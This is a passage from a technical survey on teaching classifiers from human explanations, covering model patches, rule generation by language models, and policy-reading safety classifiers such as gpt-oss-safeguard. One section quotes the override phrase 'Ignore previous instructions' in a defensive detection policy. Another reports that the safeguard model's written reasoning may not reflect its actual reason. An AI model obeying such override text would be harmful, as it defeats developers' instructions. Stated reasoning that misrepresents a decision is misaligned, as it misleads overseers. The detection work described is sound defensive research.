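| Reviews that mention stars | 93.1 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| Reviews with slang such as "bomb" | 89.1 | 91.9 | 85.2 | 93.2 |
| Literal uses of the same words | 100.0 | 88.1 | 70.1 | 100.0 |
| Clothing reviews | 89.6 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 90.1 |
| Marriages | 65.5 | 61.0 | 65.7 | 72.9 |

The gains on reviews were small, 0.5 to 4.1 points, but had no side effects on the literal uses. Text patterns lowered accuracy on star ratings because they also matched sentences such as "Will deduct 1 star for the service but otherwise everything was excellent".

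A separate test measured more directly whether the model follows a patch. It included reviews in which the food was good and the service bad, or the reverse, and patches specified which of the two should decide the label. The model's answers agreed with the patch 79.6% of the time, up from 52.1% before patching. When a patch did not apply, 99.4% of predictions stayed the same.

Murty and colleagues report that one to seven patches can match or beat fine-tuning on as many as 100 labelled examples. Fine-tuning needed more than 100 examples to match the patches on the star ratings and the marriage task, but only 16 on slang. Fine-tuning on slang also made the model much worse on literal uses. The researchers wrote the patches after reading 10 to 20 mistakes per task, and the comparison doesn't count the work of finding those mistakes.

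### Changing which words a classifier relies on

A patch changes the output but leaves the original model unchanged. In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead retrain the model so that it relies on different words. Their main application is a hate-speech classifier trained on one source and applied to posts from the social network Gab.

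Annotators see a post and a heat map of how much each word contributed to the classifier's answer. They label the post and, if the heat map looks wrong, describe the problem. For example, they might say that "Sweden" should be neutral and that "failure" should count more towards hate speech.

The method also works for film reviews. A classifier labelled "They prove more distressing than attractive" positive and gave "distressing" little weight. In the explanation, the annotator calls "distressing" X, "than" Y and "attractive" Z, and states that X is negative, Z is positive, and the three words are consecutive. The annotator gives the label "negative" and advises increasing the importance of X.

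A parser turns this description into a rule, which the system applies with strict and soft matching, much as the Neural Module Teacher does. For example, "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining" is a soft match, with "depressing" as X. From this match, the system gives the sentence the pseudo-label "negative" and generates advice to increase the importance of "depressing".

To follow the advice, the program has to measure importance. The simplest measure is how much a class's score changes when the program hides a phrase p:

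φ(p; x) = f(x) − f(x without p)

If hiding "Sweden" lowers the probability of hate speech from 0.7 to 0.4, the word's importance is 0.3. Annotators can also comment on how two phrases interact. The interaction is the change in one phrase's importance when the program hides the other. If hiding "failure" lowers the importance of "Sweden" from 0.3 to 0.1, the interaction is 0.2.

The training objective is:

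L = L′ + α (L_attr + L_inter)

L′ is the loss on the pseudo-labels. L_attr is the sum of the squared differences between each importance score and its target, which is 0 if the annotator wants the score lower and 1 if they want it higher. The score of 0.3 for "Sweden", whose target is 0, adds 0.09 to L_attr. L_inter is the same sum for interactions.

Explanations for hate speech were slow to collect because most heat maps showed nothing that annotators needed to correct. For the classifier trained on HatEval, a dataset from a research competition, annotators labelled 212 Gab posts in 80 minutes and wrote 34 explanations. The explanations strictly matched 329 posts, and 75% of the labels for those posts were correct. Another classifier was trained on text from Stormfront, a white supremacist website, and a third, trained on music reviews, was adapted to film reviews.

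The table shows results for BERT-large on the new text. The bias figure is a sum of differences, one for each group, between the share of all harmless sentences that a classifier wrongly flags and the share it wrongly flags among those naming the group. A lower figure means less bias.

| Training on the new text | HatEval: F1 | Bias | Stormfront: F1 | Bias | Film reviews: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
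| None | 31.4 | 124.3 | 41.9 | 17.1 | 87.7 |
| Labels collected in the same time | 40.7 | 175.1 | 45.0 | 24.3 | 88.5 |
| Advice about words only | 37.5 | 55.5 | 45.7 | 0.5 | 89.4 |
| Advice and pseudo-labels | 46.1 | 15.3 | 52.2 | 10.0 | 90.3 |
| All available labels | 52.5 | 98.0 | 53.8 | 142.3 | 94.4 |

Advice and pseudo-labels together did better than ordinary labels in all three cases. They also reduced bias, which ordinary labels increased. But most of the gain in F1 probably came from the pseudo-labels. With the smaller BERT-base, pseudo-labels alone raised F1 on the HatEval task from 29.5 to 45.1, and adding the advice raised it only to 46.6. The hate-speech training also included 1,400 or more randomly chosen posts that the researchers treated as harmless.

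The advice had a clearer effect on bias, but an unreliable one. In the same BERT-base test, it lowered bias from 80.2 to 49.0. When Yao and colleagues measured importance differently, bias rose to 129.5, higher than before any correction. With RoBERTa, advice alone reduced bias on both hate-speech tasks, but combining it with pseudo-labels raised bias from 61.6 to 97.8 on one and from 43.8 to 77.5 on the other.

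Adapting the Stormfront classifier to Gab also lowered its F1 on Stormfront itself, from 59.5 to 49.0. Yao and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately introduce bias through false explanations, and recommend that annotators agree on each explanation before it is used.

### Describing errors in photographs

In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) ask people to describe a pattern of errors instead of a single error. Users look at images of one class, with the model's correct answers on one side and its mistakes on the other. They then complete the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it."

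No parser is involved. The program uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable vectors, to measure how well each image matches the description. A threshold divides the training images of that class into a matching set, D₊, and a non-matching set, D₋. The program then retrains the last layer of the classifier to minimise:

max( L(D₊), L(D₋) )

Here L is the average loss on a set. Only the larger loss counts, so the classifier can't do well by getting only the easy images right. For example, if a bird classifier relies on water in the background and a user writes "forest", the classifier has to learn to recognise water birds in forests too.

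Lee and colleagues tested this with 26 non-experts, who spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two datasets, one of birds and one of celebrities' hair colour. The table shows the average result across users, using each person's best description.

| Accuracy | Birds: worst group | Birds: overall | Hair: worst group | Hair: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
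| Users' descriptions | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| Labels for every group | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

The worst group is the combination on which the classifier does worst, such as water birds on land. The descriptions helped a lot with hair colour, but part of this gain was available without them, since giving both hair classes equal weight in training already raised worst-group accuracy to 65.8%. For birds, the descriptions raised worst-group accuracy by 6.4 points but lowered overall accuracy by 11.9. Each person's best description was chosen by its worst-group accuracy, so the results look better than they would for a user without group labels.

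The researchers themselves then described 31 errors that the classifier made on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For example, it recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining it on the same images as before raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. The classifier still got most of the difficult images wrong.

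Some users gave descriptions too generic to help, such as "the model is wrong", or just named the class. The method also can't correct errors that take specialist knowledge to recognise or that people find hard to put into words.

### When a condition is too broad

A correction that is right for one example can be wrong for others that its wording covers. In one *RuleChef* experiment, the researchers told the system, "Never match number/number patterns like '1432/03'", because these were case numbers, not quantities. F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6 after a round of repairs that took 92 seconds. But taken literally, the instruction would also exclude a real quantity such as "3/4". F1 for another class, which the feedback had not mentioned, fell by 2.7 points.

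Corrections can raise a system's average score while making it much worse on some questions. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns corrections into reusable rules. After simulated corrections to 299 questions, F1 on 1,201 other questions rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. But on 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, F1 fell from 100% to 5.9%, because the system reused a rule it had learned for a neighbouring group of questions.

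Language models also tend to apply feedback too widely. If a user asks for no emojis in emails to their boss, a model may stop using them in messages to friends. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, tackle this by training on examples of where a piece of feedback does not apply. GPT-4 writes prompts that fall within its scope and others that only look as if they do. For feedback about Python coding questions, a prompt of the latter kind asks about C++ libraries. The training objective is:

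L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ L_SFT(near scope)

The L_DPO term trains the model to prefer an answer revised according to the feedback over its original answer. The L_SFT terms train it to keep giving its original answers to the other prompts.

Stephan and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B with 100 pieces of feedback. They measured how much better the model followed each piece where it applied (at most 1) and how much its behaviour changed elsewhere (ideally 0). Putting the feedback in the prompt scored 0.68 for improvement and 0.50 for unwanted change. Asking the model to reason first about whether the feedback applied reduced the unwanted change to 0.25, but also reduced the improvement to 0.40. The new training method struck a better balance, with 0.56 for improvement and 0.15 for unwanted change. Its weakness is that it relies on GPT-4 to guess where the feedback applies.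 For example, someone who wants only code in reply to Python questions may still want an explanation when they ask why a loop never ends.

Training can spread a behaviour beyond its intended scope. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company accidentally rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures while training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. It gave the rewards only when that personality was active, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. When GPT-5.5 showed the same habit in the coding tool Codex, OpenAI added a written instruction not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (Engadget, *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*). Users can remove the instruction with a short command, which is much easier than reversing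 a change to the model's weights.

The person writing a correction can also check its scope before using it. Clarify shows users which images match their description, so they can try "red square" if "red" matches the wrong ones. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024) offers a similar check for rules about a language model's output. Someone who writes a rule about "medical questions" may mean only requests for medical advice, while the model may apply it to any question about medicine. Users define each concept and see which cases the tool matches to it. The tool matched cases to concepts with 85.8% accuracy, so if a rule requires two concepts and the errors are independent, both judgements would be right about 74% of the time.

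### When two patches conflict

In the marriage task, Murty and colleagues used patches with opposite labels to correct different kinds of error, such as "If p₁ is the daughter of p₂, then label is negative" and "If p₁ and p₂ have a daughter, then label is positive." Used alone, six of the seven patches lowered F1 from the original model's 65.5, the worst of them to 49.4. Using all seven together raised it to 72.9.

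This odd result arose because the gate often gave a false condition too high a score, but usually gave a more suitable condition an even higher one. Suppose a sentence reports that Anna and Tom have a daughter, and the original model gives an 80% chance that they are married. If the only available patch is the one about being someone's daughter, and it scores 0.6, the probability falls to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the patch about having a daughter is also available and scores 0.9, the system uses that one instead, and the probability rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98.

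Even with all seven patches, the chosen condition was true in only 42.9% of the cases where patching changed the prediction. Among the changes that produced a correct answer, the condition was true in 72.3%, so at most about 59% of all the changes were correct. The higher F1 therefore doesn't mean that the model was applying the patches as their authors intended.

Choosing the highest score also doesn't settle a conflict when both conditions are true. If Anna and Tom have a daughter but are divorced, a patch about divorce should take priority over the one about children. The gate only estimates whether each condition is true, so a tiny difference between two high scores could decide the answer. The system also can't combine patches, such as Murty and colleagues' example of one stating that caviar is a food and another stating that overpowering caviar is spoiled.

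Stephan and colleagues combined two pieces of feedback by training a separate set of weight changes for each and adding the two sets together. In tests on ten pairs, the model followed both pieces about as well as it had followed each one alone. This is encouraging for feedback on different subjects, but adding weight changes provides no rule for choosing between contradictory instructions.

*TellOnce* (2026) turns users' corrections of coding agents into rules with a scope, conditions and exceptions, and compares each new rule with the existing ones before activating it. It removes an old requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it, and it does not activate feedback whose meaning or scope remains unclear.

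## Language models that write the labelling rules

ExpBERT and the written patches don't need the parsers that earlier systems used, but people can't see how the model applies a statement. A language model can instead turn the explanation into a labelling function in an ordinary programming language. This also requires no fixed grammar, and people can inspect the resulting rule.

Using language models to write labelling rules became practical only recently. In *Teach me how to Label*, Papanikolaou (2021) trained the language model T5 to translate English descriptions into labelling functions in Python. He collected functions written for Snorkel from public code on GitHub and wrote several descriptions of each, which gave 193 pairs of descriptions and functions. The best version got about 5% of its test descriptions right (roughly five out of 97). This presumably counts only exact matches,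 so a function that did the same job with different code would count as wrong. The same version scored 39 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words the output shares with a reference. Papanikolaou didn't run the functions on any data, so the experiment doesn't show how well they label.

### A function for an explanation in free wording

Writing such a short function is now routine for a language model. Take "No, because it sounds like they're just co-workers", the explanation that was beyond BabbleLabble's grammar. A model might translate it like this (the code is an invented example):

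```python
def co_workers(text):
    work = ["office", "colleague", "co-worker"]
    marriage = ["married", "wife", "husband"]
    t = text.lower()
    if any(w in t for w in work) and not any(w in t for w in marriage):
        return -1   # not married
    return 0        # abstain
```

The function labels "Alice beat Bob in the annual office pool tournament" as "not married", as the annotator wanted. The annotator mentioned only co-workers, and the model added the references to the office and colleagues and the exception for words about marriage.

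The function also has a bug. It matches strings of letters rather than whole words, so "office" matches "police officer". And it would mislabel a couple who share an office and are celebrating their wedding anniversary, because "wedding" is not on the list. A system that uses generated functions therefore needs a way to find the bad ones.

### From a task description to a trained classifier

*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* presents EXPONA, an example of a current pipeline. The user provides a one-line task description (such as "Classify movie sentiments from reviews"), a list of labels, and a small set of labelled examples. In the experiments, these sets ranged from 18 YouTube comments to 1,800 news articles.

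GPT-4.1 then writes candidate functions that look for particular words and phrases. EXPONA adds two kinds of candidate that are not written rules at all. They are small classifiers trained on random portions of the labelled examples, one kind using word frequencies and the other using sentence vectors from BERT. Each classifier abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. The system chooses the threshold that maximises:

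(1 + β²)PC / (β²P + C)

P is precision, C is coverage, and β is set to 0.1, which gives precision much more weight than coverage. Suppose a strict threshold gives a precision of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.5, while a lenient one gives a precision of 0.8 and a coverage of 0.9. The strict threshold scores 0.89 and the lenient one 0.80, so the system chooses the strict one. With β = 1, which weights both equally, it would choose the lenient one.

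Next, EXPONA tests the candidates on the labelled examples. It discards any function whose accuracy is below 90% of the best accuracy among functions of the same kind. If the best keyword function is right 80% of the time, the cutoff is 72%. EXPONA then applies a looser threshold to all three kinds together, and generates more candidates until it has enough of each kind, normally 20. This is a broader test than BabbleLabble's check against a single example. It is still rough with only 18 labelled comments, since each comment changes a function's measured accuracy by up to 5.6 points.

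Snorkel's label aggregator merges the votes of the remaining functions, and a small neural network trains on the merged votes. The table gives averages over eleven datasets, calculated from the published scores. DataSculpt and ALCHEmist are earlier systems in which a language model writes the functions.

| Source of the training labels | Coverage | F1 of the final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled examples alone | – | 72.7 |
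| DataSculpt's functions | 78.6% | 62.0 |
| ALCHEmist's functions | 95.1% | 70.4 |
| EXPONA's functions | 98.9% | 76.9 |

EXPONA did better than the other systems, but training directly on the labelled examples also beat both of EXPONA's predecessors. Its median gain over this direct training was 2.2 points, and it gained nothing on a set of biomedical articles. Zhu and colleagues' objection to weak supervision therefore still applies when a language model writes the rules. The system is cheap, though, at between half a cent and 13 cents per 1,000 texts.

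The written rules account for most of the performance. With keyword functions alone, the final classifier scored 73.9 on film reviews, compared with 74.8 for the full system. On financial comments the scores were 57.6 and 61.2.

Keyword rules fail when a text implies its meaning. One Yelp review complains that a business has closed to the public although its storefront still displays opening hours. ALCHEmist's functions looked for phrases such as "great service" and "rude staff", so they all abstained, and DataSculpt's did too. EXPONA's trained classifiers correctly labelled the review negative, but they don't give a readable reason, which a person could have done in a few words.

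### Generated functions and human-written ones

WRENCH, a benchmark for weak supervision, includes labelling functions that people wrote for each dataset. *ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2023) compared these with functions written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. The table shows the quality of the merged labels, averaged over five label aggregators and measured by F1 for text messages and Spouse, and by accuracy for the rest. In the last column, the prompt also contained hints based on keywords from the human-written functions.

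| Dataset | People's functions | Coverage | Codex's functions | Coverage | Codex with people's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 70.6 | 87.6% | 60.0 | 99.8% | 65.0 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 69.6 | 82.8% | 72.2 | 99.1% | 64.8 |
| Spam in text messages (SMS) | 11.5 | 40.5% | 61.7 | 100% | 52.7 |
| Spam on YouTube | 81.4 | 89.3% | 72.7 | 100% | 71.4 |
| Spouse | 28.2 | 25.8% | 32.5 | 100% | 31.5 |
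| News topics (AG News) | 62.8 | 69.1% | 51.0 | 69.2% | 57.6 |

Codex's functions had higher coverage on every dataset and better scores on three of the six. The largest difference, on text messages, comes mostly from coverage. The 73 human-written functions for this task each labelled only 0.7% of the messages on average, but were right 97.3% of the time. A classifier trained on their labels reached an average F1 of 60.3, and adding Codex's labels for the remaining messages raised this only to 63.9. On Spouse, which functions score higher depends on the aggregator. With Snorkel's aggregator, the human-written functions scored 49.8 and Codex's scored 39.5.

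High coverage can also mean that a function fails to abstain when it should. One of Codex's functions labels a YouTube comment as spam if it contains "subscribe", "like", "share", "comment" or "watch", and labels every other comment as genuine. It would label "I like this song" as spam. The prompt asked for a separate value when the function couldn't decide, but the function never returns it. On Spouse, Codex's functions labelled every pair and were right 80.7% of the time on average, probably less often than if they had always answered "not married".

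Newer models did better. In *The ALCHEmist* (2025, first presented in 2024), Huang, Cao and colleagues had several models write ten programs for each of four WRENCH datasets. Classifiers trained with GPT-4's programs beat those trained with the human-written functions on all four, scoring 89% against 85% on YouTube spam, 93% against 89% on text-message spam, 82% against 76% on Yelp reviews and 75% against 73% on film reviews. GPT-3.5's programs also did well on the two spam tasks but reached only 57% on Yelp and 66% on film reviews.

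WRENCH's functions favour rules that are easy to express in code, as *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) points out, so these results don't mean that GPT-4 knew more about spam or films than the people who wrote the functions. One function for the Spouse task, for example, looks for words such as "father" and "aunt" between the two names to find pairs who are probably relatives rather than spouses. Its author may have known many other signs that were harder to program.

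### Writing programs or labelling every text

A language model can label each text itself instead of writing functions. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches in their ALCHEmist experiments, using GPT-3.5 for both and training the same kind of classifier on each set of labels. Scores are accuracy, except for text messages, where they are F1.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 labels every text | Cost | GPT-3.5 writes ten programs | Cost |
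|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 87.1 | $0.096 | 89.1 | $0.004 |
| SMS | 90.7 | $0.240 | 90.0 | $0.004 |
| Yelp | 84.5 | $3.873 | 57.5 | $0.005 |
| IMDb | 73.7 | $3.400 | 66.2 | $0.004 |
| Medical abstracts | 31.1 | $1.944 | 34.6 | $0.006 |
| Cancer papers | 71.6 | $15.925 | 96.8 | $0.003 |
| Financial news | 64.1 | $0.201 | 66.0 | $0.007 |
| French reviews | 61.1 | $0.641 | 69.0 | $0.006 |

The 12.9% average improvement reported in the paper is the average relative gain on the five datasets where programs did better. Across all eight datasets, the average gain was 0.7 points, because large losses on Yelp and IMDb nearly cancelled the large gain on cancer papers. Programs probably work well on the cancer papers because the task is to tell colon, lung and thyroid cancer apart, and a paper is likely to mention the organ it is about.

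According to the paper's title, programs are 500 times cheaper. The costs in the table add up to $26.32 for labelling and about four cents for programs, which is more than 600 times less. But this saves only about $26, and 60% of the saving comes from the cancer papers. With the much more expensive GPT-4, labelling the 7,569 cancer papers cost over $1,200, while ten programs cost $0.70. The cost of labelling grows with the number and length of the texts, whereas programs cost the same however many texts they label. Programs therefore make most sense for very large collections and for rules that people expect to revise.

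Having a language model label every text can still be worth the money. In *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025) found that labelling texts directly with GPT-4o was the most accurate of three methods on six of seven datasets. This cost $254.42, which they call prohibitive, but that seems too strong if wrong labels would have expensive consequences.

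A newer paper, *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026), uses a different task, judging which of two answers to a question is better. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 programs based on ten criteria that code can express, such as logical coherence. They then used 500 labelled examples per dataset to select fewer than twenty programs and weight their votes. The programs agreed with the reference judgements 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. The programs were about as accurate as an open model with 13 billion parameters and processed 47 times as many examples per second.

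The programs also produced training labels at a fiftieth of the price of a commercial model's labels. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the system, had claimed a thousandfold saving. The setups differ, so the gap between the two figures shows how much a cost claim depends on the choice of comparison, but doesn't establish that the advantage is shrinking.

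The 2026 system also combines the two approaches, using programs to decide the clear cases and a language model to decide those where the programs abstain or disagree. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the combination was 5 points more accurate and 2.9 times as fast as the model alone.

### Repairing functions with a few labels

A generated function can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote a function that labels a text message as genuine if it contains any of ten words, including "call" and "message", which are both common in spam. Li and colleagues' system, RuleCleaner, uses a small set of labelled examples to repair such functions.

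The system first works out which votes to change on the labelled examples, changing as few as possible to meet three requirements. Every example must have votes from enough functions, enough of those votes must be correct, and every function must be right often enough. Li and colleagues recommend a threshold of about 70% for each requirement. The system then adds conditions to the functions so that they produce the new votes.

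For example, one function labels every product review that mentions "star" or "stars" as positive. Of four such reviews, two begin with "five stars" and are positive, and two begin with "one star" and are negative. To find a word that separates them, RuleCleaner uses the Gini impurity, which measures how mixed a group's labels are:

G = 1 − Σ p(y)²

Here p(y) is the share of the group with label y. The four reviews have an impurity of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Splitting them by whether they contain "one" gives two groups with an impurity of 0. Splitting them by "product", which occurs in only one of the positive reviews, gives a weighted average impurity of 0.33. RuleCleaner therefore splits by "one" rather than "product", and the repaired function labels reviews with both "star" and "one" as negative. But "five" separates these four reviews equally well, and a rule based on it would put "four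 stars" in the same group as "one star". Any customer could tell that the rule based on "one" is better, but the labelled examples don't show this.

Repairing generated functions with RuleCleaner improved their labels on eight of nine datasets, but the benefit depended heavily on the aggregator, the method that combines the functions' outputs into one label. In a separate comparison, repair raised average accuracy from 53.8% to 69.3% with one aggregator but only from 68.5% to 69.0% with a simple majority vote. Switching to majority vote without repairing the functions would therefore have given almost the same accuracy. RuleCleaner also had unusually informative examples, because the existing functions had labelled half of them wrongly. A user would have to check many more texts to collect such a set. If the functions are right 80% of the time, finding ten mistakes takes about 50 labels.

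Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4-turbo to repair functions. Its repairs raised accuracy from 71% to 81% on a fake-news task and from 60% to 70% on product reviews, compared with 92% and 77% for RuleCleaner. GPT-4-turbo tended to preserve what a function was about, for example by extending a rule about "talks" to "negotiations" and "discussions". RuleCleaner can turn a rule about negative words into one that also votes "positive" when it finds "great", which may be more accurate but is no longer the original rule. If the rule expresses a person's reason, GPT-4-turbo's repair may be preferable despite its lower accuracy.

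### Whose knowledge a generated rule contains

The invented function about co-workers starts from an annotator's idea, but most functions in these experiments start from a prompt that contains only a task description and a list of labels. ALCHEmist can add labelling rules to the prompt, but language models wrote those rules too. EXPONA and RuleCleaner use people's labels, which reflect their judgement but not their reasons.

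A model may still reproduce rules that people once wrote. Papanikolaou found his labelling functions in public code, and later models may well have trained on the same code. A generated function that looks for "subscribe to my channel" could closely resemble one that a programmer published years earlier. The rule would draw on human knowledge, but it would be the knowledge of a programmer who isn't involved in the task and has no say in how the rule works.

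A model can also supply a bad reason. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a program to tell land birds from water birds in photographs, it wrote one that compared the amounts of green and blue in the picture. A comment in the code states the assumption that green indicates land. The program classifies the background rather than the bird, but a person who reads the code can see the mistake.

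The closest test of people's reasons is the version of ScriptoriumWS whose prompts included keywords from human-written functions. Given hints such as that spam comments ask users to subscribe to their channels, Codex wrote a function that looked for "my channel" and "please subscribe" and abstained on most comments that contained neither. The average accuracy of single YouTube functions rose from 64.6% to 80.2%, but the merged labels became slightly less accurate. Across the six datasets, the hints improved the merged labels on two and made them worse on four, and Huang and colleagues found no clear pattern among the types of prompt. The researchers took the keywords from finished programs, so they did not test explanations as annotators give them.

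*DALL* gives people a larger role. To detect opinions about a politician, a user can mark "agree with" as support and "not" as negation, then specify that negation followed by support means "against". The language model looks for more phrases of each kind and suggests further rules. In a study with 18 participants, these suggestions made labelling faster and more accurate. Because every participant wrote rules, the study measured the benefit of adding the model's suggestions but not the benefit of involving people. All the participants had a background in computer science, and they filled in a form instead of explaining their labels in free text.

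There is therefore very little direct evidence that human reasons improve generated functions. None of these experiments gave a model annotators' free-text explanations and compared the resulting classifier with one based on the task description alone. Hancock and colleagues' explanations for the Spouse task could be used for this comparison. A further control could give the model explanations from an unrelated task, much as Murty and colleagues replaced the words in theirs with random ones. Without such a comparison, a good score for the co-workers function would be weak evidence that the annotator's explanation helped, since the model might have written the same function without it.

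One result suggests that outside knowledge may help on specialised tasks. In Li and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o came first on every dataset except one, where the task is to identify how a chemical and a protein are related. GPT-4o was right 27.4% of the time, while 26 functions from earlier research reached 37.9% after repair. Those functions probably drew on people's knowledge of biochemistry, but the repair also used labelled examples, so the functions alone may not explain the difference.

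Most of the other tasks involve spam, reviews or news topics, which language models already contain a lot of information about. Explanations should matter more for a category that one person has defined, such as the emails a professor considers important. She would have to explain, for example, that she considers messages from a particular colleague urgent, because a model couldn't infer this from general knowledge.

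## Language models that apply written guidance directly

A language model can also use an explanation without first turning it into a rule. The professor could write down what makes an email important to her, and the model could read her text with each new email and choose a label. She wouldn't need a parser or program, and she could change the guidance by editing a sentence. ExpBERT similarly compared statements with inputs, but it needed labelled examples to learn how to use each comparison, whereas current models can follow such guidance without them.

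### Classifiers that read a policy

Online platforms can moderate posts this way by giving the model their policy, a text that defines which content they allow. A conventional moderation classifier instead learns what is allowed from thousands of posts that people have labelled according to the policy, not from the text itself, so platforms have to retrain it when the policy changes.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that take a developer's written policy as input with every post. A gaming forum, for example, could write a policy about posts that discuss cheating. The models are free to download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger one has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip, while the smaller one has 21 billion and responds faster.

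Groq's *openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a page from a company that runs such models for customers, gives a complete example. Its policy covers attempts to override a model's instructions. The policy goes into the system message, the part of a prompt reserved for the developer, and the text to classify goes into the user's message. The policy starts with the task and some definitions, then lists what counts as a violation and what is safe, and ends with four labelled examples. For a message that begins "Ignore previous instructions" and asks how to bypass content filters, the model returns a decision in this form:

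`{"violation": 1, "category": "Direct Override", "rationale": "…"}`

The rationale is a sentence about how the message is meant to override the instructions. The developer's software can read the 1 and block the message. Developers can start from the blank template in LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which has similar parts, or from OpenAI's ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which cover subjects such as dangerous challenges.

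The online tutorial *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can handle about 10,000. It also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", because they can cause confusion and false alarms. The 2018 email system, however, got its most useful information from these words. Anyone who follows the tutorial's advice has to spell out the exceptions instead, which may be difficult if they only know that a pattern usually holds.

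Before deciding, the model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding decisions that matched those of human experts. OpenAI didn't directly train the content of the written reasoning. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. A developer can therefore read the model's stated reason for removing a post but can't be sure it was the actual reason.

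### Accuracy, cost and delay

OpenAI tested the models on two public datasets and on an internal dataset that applies several policies at once. In the internal test, an answer is correct only if the model gets the label right for every policy. The first column shows accuracy and the others show F1.

| Model | Several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
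| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the policy training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the policy training | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

An overall accuracy of 46.3% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right about 86% of the time on each would get that score. Training on policies helped most in this test, adding 11 to 14 points, compared with 2.5 to 4.2 points on the public collections.

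The table contains no conventional classifier. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, but doesn't give figures. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test that includes classifiers with fixed safety categories, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard. The researchers also test their own model, AdaGuard, which reads policies and can skip the written reasoning when a case looks easy. The next table shows average F1 over five public safety tests and one test with new policies, then the score on the new policies alone.

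| Model | Average F1 | F1 on new policies | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (fixed categories) | 74.6 | 73.7 | 0.8 |
| WildGuard (fixed categories) | 78.7 | 77.5 | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning effort | 90.5 | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium | 90.0 | 86.6 | 22.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high | 82.0 | 77.7 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B (general-purpose model) | 90.3 | 88.8 | 3.9 |
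| AdaGuard, no written reasoning | 89.3 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on difficult cases | 90.3 | 88.2 | 7.5 |

At low effort, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 12 points higher on average than WildGuard. WildGuard learned its own categories rather than the test's, so this result is consistent with OpenAI's remark about trained classifiers. The test of new policies is easier than it sounds. WildGuard scored 77.5 on it with its fixed categories, so many of the inputs must be recognisably harmful whatever the policy. Kazemi Rad and colleagues derived these policies from the categories of public safety datasets. A policy about cheating in a game would show more clearly how well a model follows a written policy, because no general safety classifier would flag cheating.

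More reasoning took much longer and didn't help. At high effort, gpt-oss-safeguard wrote an average of 1,600 tokens per input and lost more than eight points. Reasoning also did some harm in AdaGuard's training. Near the end of training, it corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the model wrote out its reasoning, and spoiled a correct one in about 17%.

Eight seconds is a long wait for someone posting a comment. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small safety classifier that takes only 26 to 73 milliseconds. Reading policies also takes a lot of computing power, and in some of OpenAI's product launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total. To limit this, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers and passes only the relevant content to Safety Reasoner. If a first classifier took 0.05 seconds and passed on 5% of posts, the average delay would fall from 8.1 seconds to about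 0.5. But harmful posts that the fast classifiers miss never reach Safety Reasoner, so OpenAI sets those classifiers to catch as much as possible.

### Reasons attached to examples

Each labelled example in Groq's policy comes with a short reason, such as "Legitimate question about capabilities". In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether such reasons improve a model's answers. They added explanations to the examples in prompts for 40 difficult tasks. The explanations helped more than matched control texts, but only large models benefited.

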